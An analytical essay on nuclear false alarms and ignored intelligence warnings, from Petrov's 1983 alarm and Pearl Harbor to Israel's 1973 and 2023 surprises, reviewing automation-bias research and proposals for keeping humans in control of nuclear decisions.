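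He could not have kept the alarm from Moscow. The computer sent it automatically to the next command post, and it apparently went all the way up to the General Staff. Petrov's contribution was a judgement about an alarm that his superiors already had. For the alarm to end in a launch, several further things would have had to happen:

1. The command posts of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces would have passed the alarm on as credible.
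2. The General Staff's duty officer would have validated it and set up a call that probably included the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. The people on the call would have agreed to send a "preliminary command". In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command connected the channels for one.
4. The General Staff would have waited for confirmation of the attack, which normally meant nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
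5. The leaders would have ordered a launch. They could also have decided not to respond.

A confirmed alarm would therefore have led at most to the preliminary command, and no American warheads would have arrived to trigger the next step. Podvig found no evidence that the higher command centres were prepared to treat the alarm as real, and thinks they would probably have recognised it as false even without Petrov. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official. This sent a warning of a Chinese missile attack to every higher command centre, and the army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed.

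Podvig's account is persuasive about the procedure but less so about what the leaders were thinking. He acknowledges that almost no Soviet documents on such incidents are available and that most of the evidence comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The military also took this alarm more seriously than others, since it set up a high-level commission that reported to the defence minister. The preliminary command carried some risk too, because it gave a reserve command post the authority to order a launch if that post detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. Sagan's criticism of redundancy also implies that several levels of checking protect a country only if each one forms its own judgement. Still, a nuclear war would have required a long series of further mistakes, and Petrov's report was one of several safeguards against it.

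#### Why he doubted it

Petrov thought a sudden attack was unlikely, even in a very tense year. He knew that the satellite system had faults, and the military had formally accepted it for service only nine months earlier. According to Chatham House, he had spent several weeks debugging its main computer. The display gave the warning the highest level of reliability, which made him more suspicious because he thought the system could not technically reach that level in that night's conditions. Readings from other satellites matched the first, but those satellites were of the same kind. The commission reportedly blamed the way the software had handled difficult lighting.

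The lack of a visible launch in the satellite pictures may have been weaker evidence of a false alarm than it seems. Podvig treats it as a failure to confirm the warning, while Chatham House says that poor weather prevented Petrov from checking the warning visually. If the satellites could not have shown him a launch, not seeing one gave him little reason to doubt the warning.

Petrov's best-known reason was that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He accepted the usual Soviet picture of an American attack, which began with a massive launch, rather than reframing it. He rejected the alarm because it did not match that picture, much as American officers had in June 1980. This reasoning would have misled him if the United States had fired a few missiles by accident, or to destroy Soviet command posts before a larger attack. Soviet designers had allowed for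 small attacks by giving the system separate warnings for a single target, a group of targets and a massive launch.

Petrov later said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. If he remembered correctly, he reported a false alarm with far more certainty than he felt, so uncertainty absorption can hide doubts about a reassuring report as well as an alarming one.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometres and came into view of a Russian warning radar on the Kola Peninsula. The rocket was much larger than earlier ones from the site, and Chatham House says its radar signature resembled that of an American Trident missile. The warning system seems to have raised an alarm. Five weeks before the launch, Norway had sent its neighbours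 a letter about it, but the radar operators probably never saw the letter.

President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", a terminal for consulting the military leadership and sending the preliminary command. Kimball and many others repeat this. Podvig doubts it, because no disinterested person with knowledge of the events has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day. Some evidence suggests that officers demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. An early Russian news report wrongly claimed that missile defences had shot the rocket down. Russia had no missile defences in the region, and the news agency withdrew the report after about an hour.

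It is unclear who first judged the 1995 alarm false, on what evidence or how quickly. This is a problem for Barrett and colleagues' risk model, which used the incident as its only case of a leader considering a nuclear response. If Podvig is right, the model may have had no such case.

### What the doubters had in common

The table compares the reasons for doubt that were available in each case.

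| Alarm | Independent evidence | Reason to distrust the system | Reason to think an attack unlikely | Did it look like the expected attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | None known | The radar was new | Khrushchev was in New York | Apparently yes |
| 1979 | Satellites detected no launches | NORAD's computer system came into use that year | None recorded | Yes |
| June 1980 | Satellites and radars detected nothing | False alarms the previous November and six days before | None recorded | No, the numbers were random |
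| 1983 | No launch visible in the pictures | The satellites were new and had known faults | No sudden attack expected | No, there were only five missiles |
| 1995 | Unclear | The warning system had a poor record | Relations with the West were good | No, there was one rocket |

Each of these is a legitimate reason for doubt by the Bayesian standard. Independent evidence was probably the most useful, since it settled the case in 1979, when the alarm looked exactly as a real attack would. But in 1979 and 1980 officers rejected one machine's report because other machines had detected nothing. They were right to rely on those machines, but this makes the cases weaker evidence of human independence from automation.

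Some of the doubt may also have come from habit, with repeated false alarms making people take new ones less seriously (the cry-wolf effect). After the 1979 alarm, Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about handling them disturbed him.

### The radar at Opana

The same reasons can lead people to reject a true warning. At 7:02 a.m. on 7 December 1941, two privates at the Opana radar station in Hawaii detected a group of aircraft approaching Oahu. They telephoned the information centre at Fort Shafter, where the officer on duty, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, told them to disregard the report. He thought the aircraft were American B-17 bombers arriving from the mainland. They were Japanese and attacked Pearl Harbor less than an hour later.

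Tyler reasoned much like the officers who were right to doubt an alarm. A flight of B-17s was due that morning, and radar was still new to the Army. The Navy had sent its commanders a war warning on 27 November, but secrecy kept it from the Army's intelligence staff in Hawaii (Copple, 2024, *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*). Given what Tyler knew, the scheduled flight may well have been a more likely explanation than an attack.

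Tyler's mistake was to accept, without checking, an explanation that merely fitted the warning. Copple notes that he did not radio the aircraft to find out whether they were friendly. Alerting the island's fighters and gun crews would also have taken so little effort that even a small chance of an attack justified it. In 1979, by contrast, officers looked at evidence that could distinguish an attack from a false alarm.

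American planners had imagined this attack. War games at the Naval War College had begun with Japanese carrier aircraft striking Pearl Harbor, and in December 1940 the admiral in charge of naval forces in Hawaii warned that Japan's first blow would probably come that way. In Lanir's terms, the attack was a situational surprise for the Navy. The lieutenant had not heard about the war games or the warning, so they could not help him.

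### Analysts whom leaders did not believe

Analysts often give leaders weeks or months of warning. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) distinguishes three requirements for a successful warning: analysts have to understand the threat in time, the warning has to reach the right people, and those people have to be receptive. At Opana, a correct detection never reached a commander, so the second requirement was not met. Leaders may be unreceptive because they are too busy, distrust the person warning them or have political reasons to ignore the message.

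Copple cites research by Borer, Twining and Burkett, who argue that US intelligence agencies gave clear warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In their account, presidents and defence officials did not recognise the warnings because these did not fit the policies they were pursuing. Hindsight can distort such judgements, because an agency that issues many warnings will have issued one before almost any attack, and leaders at the time had to pick it out from the rest.

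The Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a fairer test, because several governments faced the same danger at the same time. American and British intelligence warned of an attack three months before it happened. Copple writes that France and Germany were still surprised, because they refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious. However, governments do not share all their intelligence, so France and Germany may also have had less evidence.

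Leaders can also disbelieve a warning without saying so, by waiting for a clearer one. Copple describes a planning session at which American officers tried to define "unambiguous warning". After more than 90 minutes they disagreed more strongly than when they began. A plan that requires such a warning lets a commander put off action for as long as any doubt remains, and an enemy can create that doubt. Egypt did this before attacking Israel in October 1973. It had held exercises near the Suez Canal every year since the late 1960s to get Israel used to seeing troops there. Days before the war it announced that 20,000 reservists were going home. Israel had counted on 48 hours' notice to call up its own reserves, but began a partial call-up only on the morning of the attack.

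Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, much of the disbelief came from intelligence officers rather than politicians. Israel's head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, was watching Egypt's airfields because he expected a war to start with air strikes, as Egyptian doctrine required, but Egypt had changed its plan. Intelligence officers also dismissed Hamas's plan for the attack of October 2023. According to Copple, they read it 14 months beforehand and called it "totally imaginative".

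### Probabilities for a foreign minister

After the failure of 1973, some Israelis hoped that leaders would take warnings more seriously if analysts expressed them as numbers. Lanir and Kahneman (2006) describe trying this in *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975*. US secretary of state Henry Kissinger was negotiating between Egypt and Israel, and had passed on the CIA's view that the consequences would be dire if the talks failed. Israeli military intelligence generally agreed, but Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon, was sceptical and wanted his own analysis.

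Lanir, Kahneman and their team listed 22 events that might worry an Israeli leader, such as a change of regime in Egypt, the loss of oil from Iran or an all-out war. They asked 19 people how likely each event was before the end of 1975 if the talks succeeded, and how likely if the talks failed in any of four ways. The 19 were academics, intelligence analysts with access to secrets, and officials who had no part in the negotiations. The interviews took three hours on average. The final report had fewer than 2,000 words, because Lanir and Kahneman wanted it to work like the dials in a cockpit, which let a pilot see at once that something has changed.

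The experts thought failure would make war more likely. When the ministry's director-general saw the figure for war with Syria, he said, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." Kahneman and Lanir were shocked. Israel had lost more than 2,300 soldiers in 1973. If another war killed as many, raising its probability by ten percentage points would mean about 230 more expected deaths. Allon politely called the probabilities interesting, but said he had found the report unusually helpful because a few of its judgements and arguments had surprised him and made him think harder.

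Three decades later Lanir and Kahneman looked at the figures again and found a serious flaw. The experts had said that the outcome of the talks would not affect the chance of regime change in Jordan or Saudi Arabia. But they also thought failure would make war more likely, and a war would have made both regimes less stable. They had apparently answered an easier question, whether failed talks would directly bring down a government, instead of the question about probability. Many of their estimates were also implausibly close to 50%.

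The officials' indifference to the numbers therefore did less harm than it might have, though neither official had spotted the flaw. There was also little sign that secret information helped, since the three groups gave similar answers. The evidence is weak because only 19 people took part, but it suggests that a leader who discounts an analyst's forecast is not always being obstinate. Lanir and Kahneman still recommend short reports on specific events, because changes and disagreements can be informative even when the probabilities are poor.

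### Do leaders resist analysts more than machines?

Missile alarms and analysts' warnings differ in too many ways besides their source for these cases to show that leaders believe machines and ignore analysts. A missile alarm reports a physical event, leaves only minutes to act, and comes with a prepared response. An analyst's warning usually concerns what an enemy intends. It leaves time to wait for more evidence, and it may imply that the leader's own policy is failing. A fair comparison would give similar leaders the same warning, sometimes from a machine and sometimes from a person.

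Presidents have also rarely had to decide whether to believe a false missile alarm, because officers stopped the alarms first. The little evidence about people close to the president suggests that they took such alarms seriously. Brzezinski was ready to recommend retaliation. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* describes an earlier call to Odom about a missile that a submarine had supposedly launched off Oregon. Odom said the call had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes he had left. This was probably the alarm of 3 October 1979, when a radar mistook part of an old rocket falling out of orbit for a missile.

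Distance from the equipment may matter more than rank. Petrov had worked on the faults in his computer, and Podvig finds that Soviet operators generally regarded their warning systems as unreliable. Odom and Brzezinski heard only a conclusion, by telephone, in the middle of the night. At Opana, the privates at the radar took the aircraft seriously enough to report them, but the officer at the information centre dismissed the report. This is limited evidence, since Odom and Brzezinski are only two officials, and being close to the equipment does not guarantee good judgement.

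### Are near misses a fair sample?

Brown took some comfort from the alarms of 1980. He told Carter that the situation was very serious and that the automated parts of the system would sometimes mislead people. But Time quotes him as saying there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. A few harmless alarms cannot support such a strong claim. Suppose every serious false alarm had the same probability, q, of ending in a nuclear launch. The chance that none of five alarms led to a launch would be (1 − q)⁵. If q were 45%, this would be about 5%, so five harmless alarms rule out only values above 45% with 95% confidence.

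The record of false alarms is also biased, because if one had led to an all-out nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it. In the extreme case, where any launch would kill everyone, surviving researchers would always find that somebody had doubted the alarm in time, however dangerous the alarms had been. Some philosophers conclude that survival is then no evidence about the risk. Others reply that the existence of researchers is evidence of lower risk, because they were less likely to exist if the risk was high. In practice, many people would probably have survived a nuclear war in 1960 or 1983, and some of them would have written about its cause, so the record still has some value as evidence.

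The record also leaves out many ordinary cases of disbelief. Hardly anyone remembers the thousands of routine conferences that American duty officers held in 1979 and 1980. NORAD kept no record of false data from its own computers until June 1980, although its spokesmen thought such errors occurred two or three times a year. The Soviet record is even less complete. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents have come to light, but an alarm that an officer quickly dismissed would leave no trace. Counting only the famous cases therefore makes disbelief seem rarer and more heroic than it was.

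The record of true warnings has the opposite bias, because historians study the warnings that leaders ignored and that attacks followed. If a government believes a warning and reinforces its border, the enemy may call off the attack. The analysts then appear to have raised a false alarm, and the next government may trust them less. Nobody can work out what share of true warnings leaders believe without counting the attacks that were called off.

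Disbelieving these alarms also carried fairly little risk at the time, at least for the Soviet Union, because its forces planned to retaliate after an attack had landed. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A commander who wrongly dismissed an alarm could therefore still have responded. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has allowed for a nuclear response to reliable data about a missile launch, and a 2024 revision added mass attacks by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks that Russia may still prefer to wait, but that false alarms would become more dangerous if it really moved to launch on warning. An officer with Petrov's doubts would then have to convince superiors who would risk much more by believing him.

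## What makes an alarm easier to question

Each explanation of why people accept alarms suggests a remedy, and trying the remedy can test the explanation. If crews follow wrong alarms because they never look at the evidence, showing them the evidence should help. If they look at it and still follow the alarm, showing it to them should make little difference. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls the first case weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias.

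Such tests are not conclusive, because a remedy can work for a reason its designers did not intend, or fail because it did not remove the cause it targeted. Most remedies also either take time or make crews more sceptical, so that they would dismiss some real attacks.

### Designs that reduce automation bias

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies from the previous ten years, with 19,774 participants in total. Eleven dealt with healthcare and five with defence. The table lists the results most relevant to warning systems.

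| Change | Participants and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it | 199 people choosing substitute ingredients | They followed wrong advice less often than people who received explanations, and did about as well with correct advice |
| People judged before seeing the advice | 80 and then 160 people assessing a defendant's guilt | They agreed with wrong advice less often |
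| Doctors judged before seeing the advice | 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists | Wrong advice swayed them less, but seeing the advice first improved accuracy |
| A warning that the system could make errors | 93 people choosing job candidates | More checking |
| A reminder of personal responsibility | The same 93 people | No significant effect on checking |
| Separate scores instead of one overall score | The same 93 people | More checking, but no better decisions |
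| Explanations of the advice | 1,403 people selecting staff | No reduction in the harm from wrong advice |
| Feedback meant to match people's trust to the system's accuracy | 160 students managing uncrewed vehicles | No improvement in spotting wrong advice |

Making people do some of the work generally helped more than giving them more to read. Explanations could even backfire. When an AI system highlighted suspicious areas on mammograms, radiologists became more accurate if the system was right, but found disease that was not there if the system was wrong. They probably concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. In an experiment with 731 people solving mazes, however, explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to follow.

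These results support the idea that people stop checking because checking takes effort. That effort also makes people dislike software that requires them to check. In the ingredients experiment, people preferred and trusted the versions with explanations, although the more demanding versions protected them better against wrong advice. A military that chose its software based on operators' preferences could easily buy a version that leaves them more likely to accept wrong advice.

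Romeo and Conti acknowledge that their search terms missed several relevant studies. None of the 35 studies they did find tested a missile warning crew. In three of them, people showed no general automation bias and mainly accepted advice that fitted what they already believed.

### Raw data and where it came from

A warning display could show the crew the sensor readings, and how they reached the display, before showing the computer's classification. This would address both the missing check and uncertainty absorption, because any reasons for doubt would still be on the screen when the classification appeared.

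The experiment with job candidates only partly supports this, since people who saw separate scores checked more but did not choose better. A more unusual design gave no verdict and instead showed sixteen orthopaedists similar earlier cases as they looked for spinal fractures. Some of these cases contradicted the doctors' first impression. Romeo and Conti think this encourages reflection without replacing the doctor's judgement. A missile warning crew could see the past detections most similar to a new one, including test launches and false alarms, and classify the new one themselves.

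The evidence for showing operators where data came from is mostly from past incidents. In June 1980, a display of NORAD's outgoing messages would have shown that the false missiles appeared after the data left its computers. In November 1979, a label identifying the data as a training tape would have given officers the explanation that investigators spent months confirming. Labels could also show that two apparently independent detections had passed through the same electronics. But these remedies are easy to think of afterwards, and a fault that sends test data to live screens could also remove the label.

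A president with a few minutes to decide cannot interpret infrared readings. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that present AI systems could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis and amplify their cognitive blind spots. The raw data are therefore more useful to the crew. A leader could use a much shorter statement of the evidence and the main doubt about it, such as "one satellite, no radar, new software".

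Software might also do some of the checking. Agahi, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes a Northrop Grumman project to reduce false missile tracks by analysing an object's speed, shape and altitude. Agahi also suggests using AI to find unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to a faulty instrument. These checks would help if crews accept alarms because they have no time to investigate them. But a fault detector adds little if the fault has also corrupted the data it uses, and no analysis of a missile's flight can establish why somebody launched it. Agahi accepts that AI may lack the political and military context to recognise a real threat.

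### Recording a judgement first

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, a bias called anchoring. If anchoring makes alarms hard to dispute, it should help if decision-makers record their own judgement before seeing the alert. The experiment on defendants' guilt suggests that it does.

Judging first has drawbacks, as the experiment with radiologists and cardiologists shows. Some doctors who judged first kept their own answer when the machine's was different, and others became too trusting after the machine's answer matched theirs. In missile warning, an officer who had decided that nothing was happening might keep that view during a real attack. Timing also made a difference in a study of 40 people. Those with less time to decide after seeing the advice were more strongly anchored to it, while those with more time to study the problem beforehand relied more on themselves.

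A missile crew usually cannot judge a detection before the system reports it, but it could record the base rate at the start of each shift. Suppose an officer reads the morning's intelligence and puts the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100,000. With the error rates used earlier, an alarm would raise this to about 1%. The written figure would make it harder for the officer to decide after an alarm that an attack had seemed likely all along. Recording it would take a minute a day, but the figure would be misleading if a crisis broke out during the shift and nobody revised it.

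One officer could also examine the sensor data without seeing the computer's classification. In Skitka's flight simulator, pairs did no better than individuals, perhaps because both people relied on the same aid. If so, hiding the aid's output from one of them should help. The military would need more trained staff, and comparing the two judgements would take time.

Jovchevski and colleagues discuss two ways for software to slow people down before they defer to it. A "reflection machine" prompts operators to explain their reasons, and a "defeater" is information that would undermine the system's conclusion. Both are better suited to countering strong automation bias than a fuller display, because they make the operator deal with the contrary evidence. A crew with about three minutes to report could respond to only one or two such prompts.

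### Drills with planted faults

Complacency grows because a good system gives its operators little practice at catching errors. Trainers can provide that practice by planting errors. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with the help of a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen some of the computer's rare failures during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. This is fairly direct evidence that inexperience with failure is one cause of complacency, though the experiment was small.

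The thesis on nuclear crises supports the same conclusion, because one absurd alarm made its participants more sceptical. But neither experiment shows that people would still respond to a true alarm. If crews discover a fault at the end of every drill, they will learn to expect one.

The order of the examples also matters. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 116 people in which those who first saw an AI system do well relied on it more and made more errors. Those who first saw it fail made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. The study's researchers propose showing users both correct and incorrect results before they use a system. For a warning crew, that would mean mixing planted faults with simulated attacks that call for a response.

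Planting faults in a live system would be dangerous. Suppose a warning centre secretly ran ten realistic drills a year, and the chance of a real attack was 1 in 1,000 a year. Convincing signs of an attack would then be about 10,000 times as likely to come from a drill as from a real attack, and a sensible officer would hesitate. An officer could also mistake a drill for a real attack, as happened in the Hawaii alert. Separate training equipment avoids both problems, but crews then know they are in a drill and may check more carefully than they would on an ordinary night.

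### Teaching crews the error rates

Crews may also trust an alarm because they confuse the share of attacks the system detects with the share of its alarms that are real. Training can correct this by teaching them the share of alarms that are real, which was about one in a thousand in the invented peacetime example.

The evidence that this changes behaviour is mixed. In the experiment with job candidates, people checked more after being told that the system made errors, and Skitka's lessons on the two kinds of automation error reduced errors of commission. But feedback did not help the students managing uncrewed vehicles. The students in Skitka's first experiment underestimated their aid's accuracy and still followed most of its wrong instructions, so knowing the error rate is of little use to people who don't then check the gauges.

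False alarm rates from peacetime may also be wrong in a crisis, when they matter most. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. It could also mislead a crew that has learned in peacetime that almost every alarm is false, since an alarm in a crisis is much more likely to be real. Training therefore has to cover both situations, but nobody has the data to teach the false alarm rate in a crisis.

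### Premortems and red teams

Better displays do not help an officer who sees a problem with an alarm but is afraid to mention it. *Reducing nuclear weapons risk* (Messmer, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2023) recommends several exercises that make criticism part of people's work. In one of these, the premortem, a group imagines that its plan has failed and suggests why. Officers might imagine that their country has launched missiles on a false alarm, and each suggest how it could have happened. Because everyone has to name a weakness, nobody looks disloyal for doing so. The exercise may also turn up explanations that a system's designers left out.

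A red team argues against the group's view or plays the adversary. Outsiders can criticise more freely than insiders, who know the subject better but are more loyal to their colleagues. Whoever plays the adversary should know the adversary's country well, or the group will test its plan against an oversimplified picture of the adversary. Messmer and colleagues suggest that junior staff speak before senior staff and that votes be anonymous.

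These proposals draw on consultations with 35 former officials and experts from 13 countries, and on behavioural research in other fields. The consultations are good evidence that overconfidence and silence are familiar problems in nuclear policy, but they don't show that a premortem would have prevented a particular mistake. Some of the former officials also said senior people often think they need no further training, so the exercises may not reach those who make the final decision.

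Almost all the work of making an alarm easier to question has to happen before the alarm. Messmer and colleagues advise leaving at least a day or a night between discussing an issue and deciding it, where the situation allows. Analysts following a list of indicators can often wait that long, but a president facing a missile alarm can do so only if the country is prepared to absorb an attack and retaliate later.

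### Israel's devil's advocate unit

After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small department to argue against its own assessments. It was nicknamed *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". In *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the research division, wrote that the department's papers went straight to the director of military intelligence and the main decision-makers. Its objections could therefore reach them without passing through the analysts it criticised.

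Military intelligence still had the department in October 2023, but giving some officers the job of objecting had not been enough to overturn the belief that Hamas was deterred. According to Shapira, political leaders, senior commanders and the intelligence agencies all shared that belief and began to doubt it only on the night before the attack.

This failure could have happened because the department accepted the belief too, or because it objected and nobody acted. If it accepted the belief, that would suggest that people with similar training made the same mistake, and the remedy would be to recruit from outside. If it objected, that would suggest that it lacked authority, and requiring commanders to answer each objection in writing might help. The department may still have been useful in the preceding decades, since any error it prevented would have left little trace.

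A permanent devil's advocate has another weakness. If the department objects to every assessment, a commander can learn only from its arguments, not from the fact that it objected. Busy commanders may stop reading the arguments, which is the cry-wolf effect again.

### Shapira's proposal

Shapira wants warning staff to look for failures in their own side's assumptions by using the Key Assumptions Check, in which analysts write down the beliefs that support a conclusion and examine each one. Intelligence agencies already use it on their own work. Shapira would apply it to commanders' assumptions, particularly about their power to influence the enemy.

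In Gaza, for example, Israeli analysts could have written down their beliefs that Hamas was deterred, that the border barrier would stop a large raid, and that Hamas valued work permits and Qatari money more than war. They could then have listed what they would expect to see if each belief were false. Hamas's attack plan, which Israel obtained in 2022, would have counted against at least the belief about the barrier. Officers dismissed the plan partly because they believed Hamas could not carry it out.

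Shapira's own account suggests two reasons for caution. During 2023, Israeli intelligence agencies warned political leaders, in writing and in person, that the country's overall deterrence was weakening, but they apparently did not apply this to Hamas in Gaza, and the head of military intelligence research expected an attack from the north. The Israeli army had also spent about two decades looking for "relevancy gaps", Lanir's term for serious mismatches between an organisation's picture of the world and reality, so the idea of questioning assumptions was familiar, yet Israel was still surprised. Shapira replies that public documents do not make clear whether that effort included intelligence staff and early warning. If it did not, nobody has yet tried his proposal.

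The proposal would take analysts' time away from watching the enemy. Shapira also recognises that it could expand early warning to cover all of intelligence and make it unclear who is responsible for it. He wants commanders to help produce these warnings, which would make them harder to ignore. But those commanders would be judging their own policy, and he offers little protection against their influence beyond urging intelligence officers to remain sceptical.

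### Does it help if a human must decide?

The remedy with the most political support is requiring a human to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said that humans should control that decision. Chatham House describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions and suggests extending it to all nuclear-armed states. The commitment is narrower than that, because a human can control the decision while relying on AI for all the information behind it.

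Stated American policy goes further. According to Vox, US Strategic Command has said that a human will remain in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". The word "informing" appears to cover early warning. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call the agreement with China a valuable first step but say much remains to be done. They also report that bringing AI into nuclear operations is currently a low priority for the Pentagon, which is concentrating on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

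The political scientist Nathan Orlando argues for human judgement in the journal *Survival*. According to RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian news report on the article, he argues that deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation, all of which involve people. Orlando accepts that automated retaliation would have the advantage of working even if an attack had destroyed part of the command system. But he thinks it would also make irreversible escalation more likely, and he cites the false alarms of 1960 and 1983 as cases in which human judgement prevented disaster.

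The 1983 example is weaker than he suggests. He claims that Petrov did not report the alarm and that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had, but Podvig's reconstruction contradicts both points. The two cases still support a more limited argument, that both men helped by using knowledge the computer's warning did not include. Slemon knew to ask where Khrushchev was, and Petrov knew that his satellites were unreliable.

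A human without such knowledge adds much less. In his slides *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, Slovic's co-author, asked what "in the loop" would mean for a president "being informed only by screens driven by GPT", an AI language model. Suppose a machine reports 1,000 false attacks for every real one, and a president who sees only its reports refuses half of its recommendations to launch. The president would prevent 500 mistaken launches but also refuse half of the justified ones, as would happen if the decisions were made by coin toss.

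Even this reluctance could be worthwhile, because a country whose forces can survive an attack loses little by refusing to launch at once. But the benefit would come from caution rather than insight, and a government could get the same caution by setting a stricter threshold. People also aren't always cautious. *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* argues that cognitive biases and emotions can distort leaders' decisions and make escalation more likely.

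Some proposals would therefore extend human control to the earlier steps. Erin Dumbacher, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, wants people to stay in control of early warning as long as AI systems invent facts, according to Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, a Bulgarian summary of her article. A declaration by Nobel laureates, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, calls for more time to check information and for at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. More time gives people a chance to find information that the system has not provided. Requiring a second person protects against one reckless leader, but not against a false alarm if both people have heard the same briefing.

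Governments may also see an advantage in breaking the rule. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz asked more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public about an imaginary Russian attack on Estonia, in which Russia threatened NATO with nuclear weapons. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* reports that when a machine controlled the threatened strike, the public were over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and the politicians were about 9% more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence. Most people did not change their position, but the effect is large enough to tempt a government that wants its threats to look credible. A government could also falsely claim to have such a system, and its adversaries might be unable to tell.
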